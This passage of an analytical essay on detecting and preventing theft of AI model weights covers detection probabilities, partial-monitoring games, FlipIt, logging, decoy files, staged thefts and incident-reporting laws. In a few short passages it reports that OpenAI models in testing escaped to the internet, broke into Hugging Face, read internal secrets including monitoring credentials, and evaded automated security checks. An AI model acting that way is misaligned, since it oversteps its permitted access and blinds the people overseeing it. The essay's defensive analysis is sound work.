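| 90% | 2.4% | 5.6 years | 0.1 | 22% |
| 50% | 11% | 10 years | 1 | 69% |
| 10% | 18% | 50 years | 9 | 87% |

A year with no detected theft is reassuring if monitoring is good, because it lowers the chance that a theft occurred from 20% to 2.4%. If monitoring is poor, the chance falls only to 18%.

The number of missed thefts in the fourth column is (1 − d) ÷ d, which doesn't depend on how often thieves strike. If thefts became half as common, a company with d at 10% would wait 100 years instead of 50 to discover one, but it would still miss nine on average before then. A company that relies on its first discovered theft to prompt reforms should therefore consider how many thefts it can withstand, as well as how many years it is likely to have.

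These waits are based only on thefts that the company discovers in the year they occur. Including later discoveries, such as Marriott's after four years, would shorten the waits but would not help with the share π of thefts that nobody ever discovers.

All this assumes that the company knows d, its chance of detecting a theft. If it doesn't, a long period without detected thefts may be a sign of poor monitoring. Suppose a company is sure that thieves have a 20% chance of success each year, but thinks its d is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The chance of detecting no thefts in ten years is 14% if d is 90% and 82% if d is 10%. After ten years without a detection, the company should therefore be 86% confident that its d is 10%.

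The company could instead conclude that thefts are rarer than it thought. Its records cannot show whether this is true, because the chance of a year with no discovered theft depends only on the product qd. A company with a 2% yearly chance of theft and a d of 90% has a 1.8% chance of discovering a theft each year, and so does a company with an 18% chance of theft and a d of 10%. Both would probably have clean records for decades, although the second would suffer nine times as many thefts. To find out which company it resembles, it has to measure d directly, for instance by staging thefts.

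### Apple tasting and the price of looking

In some learning problems, the learner sees the results of only some of its choices. Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000) called one such problem *Apple tasting*. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) describes a version in which an orchard must decide whether to sell each apple or taste it. Selling a rotten apple costs one unit, and so does tasting a healthy one, because nobody will buy it afterwards. The orchard learns whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it.

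*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) points out the same problem in spam filtering and in decisions about releasing prisoners. Users rarely check emails that a filter has marked as spam, so the filter usually gets no correction when it hides a good one. If a court keeps someone in prison because it expects them to reoffend, nobody learns whether they would have.

A security team can investigate a strange login or dismiss it. Investigating takes time but may reveal whether there is an intruder. If the team dismisses the login, it doesn't find out whether that was a mistake, so a team that dismisses every login of a certain kind will never see evidence that it should stop.

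Learning only from investigated activity is harder when intrusions are rare, as a security version of an example from Raman and colleagues shows. Suppose exactly one account on a long list belongs to an intruder, and a team repeatedly decides whether to investigate activity on one of the accounts. If the team always learned the truth afterwards, it could trust every account until it made one mistake, which would identify the intruder's account. If it learns the truth only by investigating, it could trust that account forever, and the smallest number of mistakes that any method can guarantee over T decisions grows as √T. If all accounts but one belong to intruders, the team can investigate everything until it finds the legitimate account, again making only one mistake.

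The remedy is to carry out some inspections that do not look worthwhile in themselves. Long and colleagues showed how to turn a method designed for full feedback into one that sometimes inspects at random. If the original method would wrongly inspect at most M₊ times and wrongly skip at most M₋ times, the new one makes at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes on average over T decisions. For a method that makes at most five mistakes of each kind, the limit rises from 10 to about 452 over 10,000 decisions. This is still below 5% of decisions, and the percentage keeps falling as T grows.

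Chase and Mehalel proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) that whenever a learner can succeed with random tasting, a learner without randomness can succeed too, provided that one of the rules under consideration is always correct. Inspectors can also concentrate on the cases where they are least certain. One of the two methods in *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* calculates how uncertain each prediction is and uses this to balance learning against immediate losses.

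How well a learner can do depends on what its choices reveal. Antos and colleagues sort these learning problems by how fast regret grows. Regret is the learner's extra loss compared with making the best single choice every time. The last column omits constants and slowly growing factors.

| Class | Example | Growth of regret | Regret after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Apple tasting | √T | 100 |
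| Hard | Every look costs something, even when it finds a problem | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| Hopeless | No choice reveals anything | T | 10,000 |

A fourth class is trivial, because one choice is best in all circumstances. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) explains that in the hopeless class, the learner cannot distinguish between choices that would each be best in different circumstances.

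Which class a company is in depends on its intruders and its records. If a thorough investigation reliably exposes an intruder, the company is in the easy or hard class, and paying for investigations will work in the long run. If the intruder has deleted the logs and left nothing on the machines, an investigation finds nothing whether or not there was a theft, and the company would learn nothing from more investigations of the same kind. Better logging can move the company out of this hopeless class by preserving evidence that an investigation can find.

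Random inspections also let a company estimate how many thefts it has missed. It counts each theft it finds as one divided by the probability of inspecting that transfer, a principle Antos and colleagues use in their algorithm. If a company thoroughly checks a random 2% of 10,000 outgoing transfers and finds one theft, it should estimate that there were 50 in total. This estimate is right on average only if the check detects every theft among the inspected transfers. If it detects only half of them, the estimate should be 100.

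Sampling works poorly for very rare events. If 10 of the 10,000 transfers were thefts, a 2% sample would miss all of them 82% of the time. If only one were a theft, the sample would miss it 98% of the time. For model weights, the company can often do better by allowing so few transfers that it can check them all, as with the five approved transfers a month in the earlier example. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner who can choose which case to consider next, much as an analyst can with a queue of alerts.

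Apple tasting also assumes that mistakes are tolerable. In an easy game, the average mistake rate falls towards zero, but the total number of mistakes keeps growing. For a spam filter, 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 emails are a nuisance. But a low average would not make up for even one mistake that let someone steal a dangerous model.

### FlipIt and acting without feedback

A defender who cannot see attacks can still act on a schedule. Changing a password every month shuts out anyone who had stolen the old one, even if nobody noticed the theft. *FlipIt*, a game that van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) developed at the security company RSA, models this kind of defence. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, notes that RSA had suffered a targeted attack in 2011.

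Two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any time by pressing a button, but each press carries a penalty. Neither sees the other's presses, and a player learns who was in control only by pressing the button. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus their penalties averaged over time. In the basic version of the game, players ignore what a press reveals, so each could write down a complete schedule of presses before the game begins.

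Suppose a company changes a password every 30 days, a thief steals the current one every 60 days, and neither knows the other's timing. Each stolen password works for 15 days on average, so the thief has access 25% of the time. If the company changes the password every 10 days, that average falls to five days and the thief has access 8.3% of the time.

The faster schedule may also make the thief give up. If each theft costs as much as 10 days of access are worth, stealing is worthwhile when it gives the thief 15 days of access but not when it gives only five. van Dijk and colleagues conclude that a defender should move often where moves are cheap, and suggest frequently rebuilding virtual machines from clean copies. They also advise designers to assume that attackers will repeatedly take complete control of their systems.

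If a company changes its password on a regular schedule, a thief who learns when the last change was can steal the next password as soon as it is set and use it for almost the whole period. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender can counter this by choosing the intervals at random from an exponential distribution. The time since the last change then gives no clue to when the next will come, so knowing it doesn't help the thief, whose best response is to steal the password at regular intervals.

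FlipIt therefore shows how a company can limit an intruder's access without ever discovering a breach. But van Dijk and colleagues apply the game to attackers who want lasting control, and distinguish them from attackers with a "one-time mission". Copying model weights is such a mission. When the company changes a password, the thief loses access to the company's systems but keeps the files. Under FlipIt's scoring, the company would be back in control even while the thief kept running the model elsewhere. *FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) develops a related game for stealthy attacks that leak information.

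Stolen model weights are more like a stolen decryption key than a stolen password. Van Dijk and colleagues note that a thief can read messages with a stolen decryption key at little risk of discovery, whereas using a stolen signing key, as Microsoft's intruders did, can reveal the theft. Replacing a decryption key can at least protect later messages, but once weights are stolen, changing the passwords that guarded them can protect only the company's next model.

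Frequent changes can still help before the copy is complete. In the earlier example, a thief with continuous access could copy one terabyte in 31 days under an egress limit of 3 megabits per second. With access 25% of the time, the thief would need about 124 days, and with access 8.3% of the time, about a year. These estimates assume that the thief can continue the copy after each interruption.

The slower copy might not deter the thief, because the whole model is worth far more than a few days of access. The thief needs about two break-ins to finish if they last 15 days on average, and about six if they last five. If each cost $1 million, the shorter break-ins would raise the cost of the theft from about $2 million to $6 million, still far below the nearly $200 million reported for training Gemini Ultra. But the extra break-ins would give the company more chances to notice. If each had an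 independent 10% chance of discovery, the company's chance of catching the thief would rise from 19% with two break-ins to 47% with six.

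## Ways to measure and improve the chance of detection

A company that notices only one break-in in ten can try to raise that figure and test whether it has succeeded. Most of the available measures strengthen only one or two of the six steps from theft to reform. For example, keeping logs for longer preserves evidence but doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. A decoy file can trigger an alarm when an intruder opens it, but can't show what else the intruder opened.

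### Logs that last and that an intruder cannot edit

Keeping logs longer preserves the trace that a theft leaves (step two) and gives investigators material for steps four and five. The 393-day BRICKSTORM intrusions are good evidence that the usual 90-day log retention is too short. Mandiant suggests keeping the cost down by copying a filtered selection of logs to long-term storage, starting with logins, programs run, access to sensitive systems and gains in administrator rights.

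Cost is a weak objection to keeping records for years when the aim is to protect model weights, because the most useful records are small. If the systems that hold the weights produce 1,000 access records a day, each of one kilobyte, ten years of them would take up less than 4GB. Hourly totals of the data leaving each of 10,000 machines, at 100 bytes per entry, would add about 9GB a year. A company could keep both indefinitely, and investigators could check years later which accounts had opened the files and which machines had sent out a terabyte.

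An intruder with administrator rights can delete or edit logs stored on the same machine. Mandiant therefore recommends sending logs directly to a central store and setting an alert for any machine that unexpectedly stops sending them. The store needs separate logins, or an intruder who takes over the company's main accounts can tamper with it too. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored inside the company, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about the agents.

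A company has to check regularly which of its systems are sending logs, as well as how long it keeps them, because better storage doesn't help with systems that produce no logs or that the company doesn't know it has. Mandiant finds that companies often leave the software that runs their virtual machines out of central logging. In one case, an attacker ran an extra virtual machine on a computer hosting this software, and it did not appear in the list of machines.

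### Searching old logs for new clues

After an intrusion, investigators often publish the internet addresses, file fingerprints and other signs that the intruder left. Other organisations can then search their old logs for these signs. This gives them a second chance at step three, because a connection that looked harmless last year may match an address investigators have since linked to a spy group. Bilge and Dumitras found 11 previously unknown zero-day flaws by searching old download records, which shows that the approach can work.

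Such searches take few resources and are easy to automate, but they cover only the period for which the company still has logs. If the company keeps logs for 90 days, a search will find no trace of an intruder who left six months ago. Mandiant considers searches for single known signs less effective against groups that deliberately avoid leaving them. The searches would also miss a state that used new tools and servers for a single target.

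### Hunting without an alarm

In a hunt, analysts look for an intruder even though no alarm has gone off. They might rank every account by how much data it sent out last month and ask the owners of the top ten to explain, or compare a server with one they know to be clean. Mandiant considers these methods much more effective against sophisticated intruders than searches for known signs, and says that regular hunting can significantly shorten dwell time. Mandiant bases this advice on long experience of investigations, but it also sells security services. A controlled comparison of companies that hunt with companies that don't would be stronger evidence.

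The OpenAI case gives some support for having people look. According to The Next Web, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, but put less effort into avoiding detection by humans. A human spy would probably be more careful about that.

If a quarterly hunt has a 30% chance of finding an intruder who is present, four independent hunts have a 76% chance of finding the intruder at least once. But if the intruder is on a network appliance that the hunters never examine, all four hunts will fail for the same reason. Changing what the hunters examine may therefore improve the chance of detection more than hunting more often.

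Hunters also need the authority to act on what they find. An OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 that models in testing were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. The models broke into Hugging Face in July.

### Decoy files

A decoy is a fake file, account or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. Decoys strengthen step three, and can do so while the thief is still searching for the weights.

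Suppose a company stores nine fake weights files alongside the real one. A thief who can't tell them apart and opens them in random order has a 90% chance of opening a fake before the real one. With k fakes, the chance is k ÷ (k + 1). The chance falls to almost zero if the thief has taken over the account of an engineer who uses the weights every day, because the thief can see which file the engineer opens. An employee who knows which files are fake can also avoid them.

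Fake passwords might catch some intruders that other alarms miss. If one of the passwords that the BRICKSTORM group took from copied virtual machines had been fake, the group would have set off an alarm when it tried to log in with that password.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tested decoys with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the NCSC concluded that decoys can reveal hidden intrusions but that organisations face several barriers and risks in using them. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* describes the results so far as positive, but includes a warning that decoys could give a false sense of security. The NCSC also found it hard to measure what decoys achieve, so the trials are better evidence that decoys can work than of how often they do.

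### Outside examinations for past intrusions

A company can also hire outside investigators to look for past or present intruders even when it has no reason to suspect one. If the investigators find something, they can go straight to steps four and five. They may also recognise an intruder they have seen on another client's network, as Fox-IT did when its work for an airline led it to NXP.

A clean result is weak evidence against theft if the examination could easily miss one. Two reviews of Starwood's security missed its long-term intruder. As with a silent year, if an examination would find half of unnoticed thefts, a clean result lowers the estimated probability of theft only from 20% to 11%. If the relevant logs are gone, the examination may find far fewer than half, and a clean result would lower the probability even less.

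Examiners need access to sensitive systems, which gives a thief more people to recruit or impersonate. The company can reduce this risk by letting examiners work on copies of the logs, away from the machines that hold the weights.

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, can hunt for threats on other federal agencies' systems without asking their permission or giving them advance notice. That power doesn't extend to private AI companies, which outsiders can search only if invited.

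### Estimating d with staged thefts

None of these measures shows a company what share of thefts it would notice. To estimate that share, d, it can stage thefts and count how many its staff discover:

1. Create a dummy file as large as the real weights and protect it in the same way.
2. Decide how long staff have to discover the theft, and what counts as a discovery. An alert that nobody opens should not count.
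3. Choose methods of theft at random from a list of plausible ones. Testers who always pick the easiest way in would make d look too low.
4. Have the testers copy the file out without warning the security team, and record whether the team recognises the theft in time.

If the team detects 18 of 20 thefts, the best estimate of d is 90%. But even a perfect score leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of detecting all n independent thefts is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

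| Staged thefts, all detected | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The tests must also be independent. If the 20 thefts use only five methods, and the team either catches every theft that uses a given method or misses them all, the company has in effect run five tests, and the miss rate could be 45%.

Slow thefts take a long time to test. Twenty tests in a row, each lasting 122 days (the median for espionage), would take almost seven years. Running them at the same time is quicker, but staff who discover one will start looking for others, so the results will not be independent.

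CISA staged an intrusion at a large US federal agency in 2023. The Virginia Fusion Center (2024) explains that such exercises begin with an unannounced imitation of state hackers, which measures how long real ones might remain on the network. CISA's team reached sensitive servers and used its access to compromise a partner organisation. The agency's security staff had not noticed the intrusion when CISA told them about it after five months, according to SecurityWeek. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that the agency had failed to collect, keep and analyse logs effectively, and that bureaucracy and decentralised teams had hindered its defenders.

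This exercise provides very little information about d, because a team that catches 95% of intruders would still fail a single test one time in 20. It is better evidence that a large organisation can miss a capable intruder for five months, and it revealed faults that the agency could fix.

A larger problem is that testers can imitate only attackers they know about. CISA's team simulated known methods of state hackers. The most capable groups may use methods that no investigator has seen, and more tests of known methods would not show whether a company can detect those. Suppose a company catches 95% of staged thefts and of real thefts by criminals, but only 10% of thefts by the best state hackers. If each group were responsible for half of the real thefts, d would be about 53%. A good score is therefore best read as an upper limit on how well the company would do against the best attackers.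 A company that scores badly would probably do poorly against all attackers.

### Notice from governments and other companies

In 34% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, an outsider other than the attacker told the victim about the breach, so an AI company has good reason to make it easy for outsiders to report one. An outside warning can reveal a breach that the company's own monitoring missed at step three, as happened at Yahoo and NXP.

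Several things can prevent an outsider from alerting an AI company to the theft of its model weights. The outsider may not know about the theft, or an intelligence agency may stay silent to protect its source. An agency that wants to help may still be unable to share classified details with employees who lack a security clearance. Another company may stay silent because it fears embarrassment, a lawsuit or a breach of its contract with a client. Even a willing outsider may not know whom to call, and a vague warning from a stranger can look like a hoax.

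An AI company can make it easier for others to warn it of a theft by publishing a monitored contact address, having some staff cleared to receive classified warnings, and agreeing in advance with its competitors on what they will share. It also has to be able to check a warning. After the State Department's warning, Microsoft took ten days to discover that someone was using Microsoft's own key. A company that hasn't kept its old logs might never be able to confirm a warning about a theft two years earlier.

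### What reporting laws require

AI companies have new duties to report serious incidents, but the rules differ on whether the theft of model weights counts as one.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to comply with the Act, sets a deadline for reporting stolen weights. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains that state's reporting rules, and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains New York's.

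| Rules | Which thefts of weights count | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Any access to the weights, or transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or the model itself | 5 days after the company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California, SB 53 | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that one has happened |

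Because of the condition about injury, if a foreign state copied a model and used it quietly for research, the theft itself would not be reportable in California or New York, even if the company noticed the same day. It could become reportable later if someone was hurt as a result, but the company would have to know about both the theft and its connection to the injury. Lawmakers chose this limit. An analysis by the California Legislature says that changes to the bill included narrowing some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

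The European definition is broader, but it may not cover every model. The Next Web points out that the AI Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. The Code of Practice covers development before release and includes measures to protect unreleased weights, so a company that follows it might still report the theft of an unreleased model.

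New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration has opened for large developers, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November. Illinois has also passed a law on incident reporting by frontier AI developers (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

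All the deadlines in the table start when the company learns something, so they don't apply to a theft that it hasn't noticed. If a company noticed a theft after 122 days, the report would be due by day 125 in New York and day 137 in California. Suppose companies suffer ten reportable thefts, notice each with a probability of 10%, and report every one they notice. However short the deadline, the authorities would receive one report on average, and there is a 35% chance that they would receive none.

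A duty to report thefts can discourage a company from looking for them, because searching harder gives it more to report. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, but a company that never discovers a theft cannot break this rule.

Duties that apply before an incident are more useful against unnoticed thefts. The European Commission's chapter includes a register of every place where a company stores its weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, frequent staged attacks, and a secure way for outsiders to report security problems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers how they secure unreleased weights and identify incidents. These plans can be enforced without a known theft, but each company writes its own, and a vague plan may commit it to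 very little.

Reports could also help other AI companies, since a thief who succeeded once may try again elsewhere. But SB 53 names the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of incident reports, and does not mention other developers. California will start publishing summaries in 2027 and New York in 2028, but only once a year and with identifying details removed. A company that wanted to warn its competitors in time would have to contact them directly.

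### Detection or prevention

A company that finds its chance of detecting a theft (d) is low can spend money on raising it, or accept that it will miss most thefts, act as if someone is already trying to steal the weights, and spend the money on making theft harder. The choice depends heavily on whether an alarm would come before or after the thief had finished copying.

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a theft that would succeed if nobody noticed, and that losing the weights would cost $1 billion. One programme would raise d from 10% to 50%, and another would halve the chance of such a theft. If the company discovers a theft only after the copying is complete, assume it can still avoid 5% of the loss, for example by warning the government. These figures are illustrative.

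| Programme | Yearly benefit if discovery comes after the copying | Yearly benefit if discovery stops the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Raise d from 10% to 50% | $4 million | $80 million |
| Halve the chance of a theft | About $100 million | $90 million |

If each programme cost $50 million a year, prevention would be worth the money in both cases, but detection would be worth it only if it worked in time. The table leaves out what the company might learn from discovering a theft, which could be valuable. But if the company already knows which weakness it would fix after a theft, it can fix that weakness now.

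The time available for stopping a theft may also be shrinking. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that the fastest attackers moved data out four times as quickly in 2025 as in 2024. If an unrestricted thief needs a quarter of the time, a security team that takes a day to examine an alert is more likely to be too late. An egress limit restores that time by slowing the transfer, so it also makes spending on detection more worthwhile.

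Prevention disrupts everyday work more than detection does. The measures in the European Commission's chapter include encrypting stored weights, decrypting them only in temporary memory, using protected hardware where appropriate, and limiting how many people have direct access. Researchers who need the weights would wait longer for approval and find it harder to experiment quickly. A company that accepted these delays might fall behind competitors that did not. It would also find it hard to justify the expense to its board, because it could not show that the attacks it was paying to stop were happening.

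Detection interferes less with research, but it needs analysts who can investigate alarms, most of which will be false. Close monitoring can also damage trust among staff, and a central store of logs shows an intruder who has access to what. A company could spend a great deal on detection against the most capable states without knowing whether d had risen, because it has no realistic way to test itself against them.

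Spending only on prevention would be a mistake too, since controls can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons were off on some platforms for almost a year. If someone switched off an egress limit for maintenance and forgot to turn it back on, a staged theft would be one of the few ways to discover the lapse.

For model weights, there is a stronger case for putting prevention before detection when d, the chance of detection, is low or unknown. Permanent records of access to the weights are still worth buying early because they cost so little, as are alarms that can stop a copy before it is complete. A company with many small losses could reasonably put detection first.
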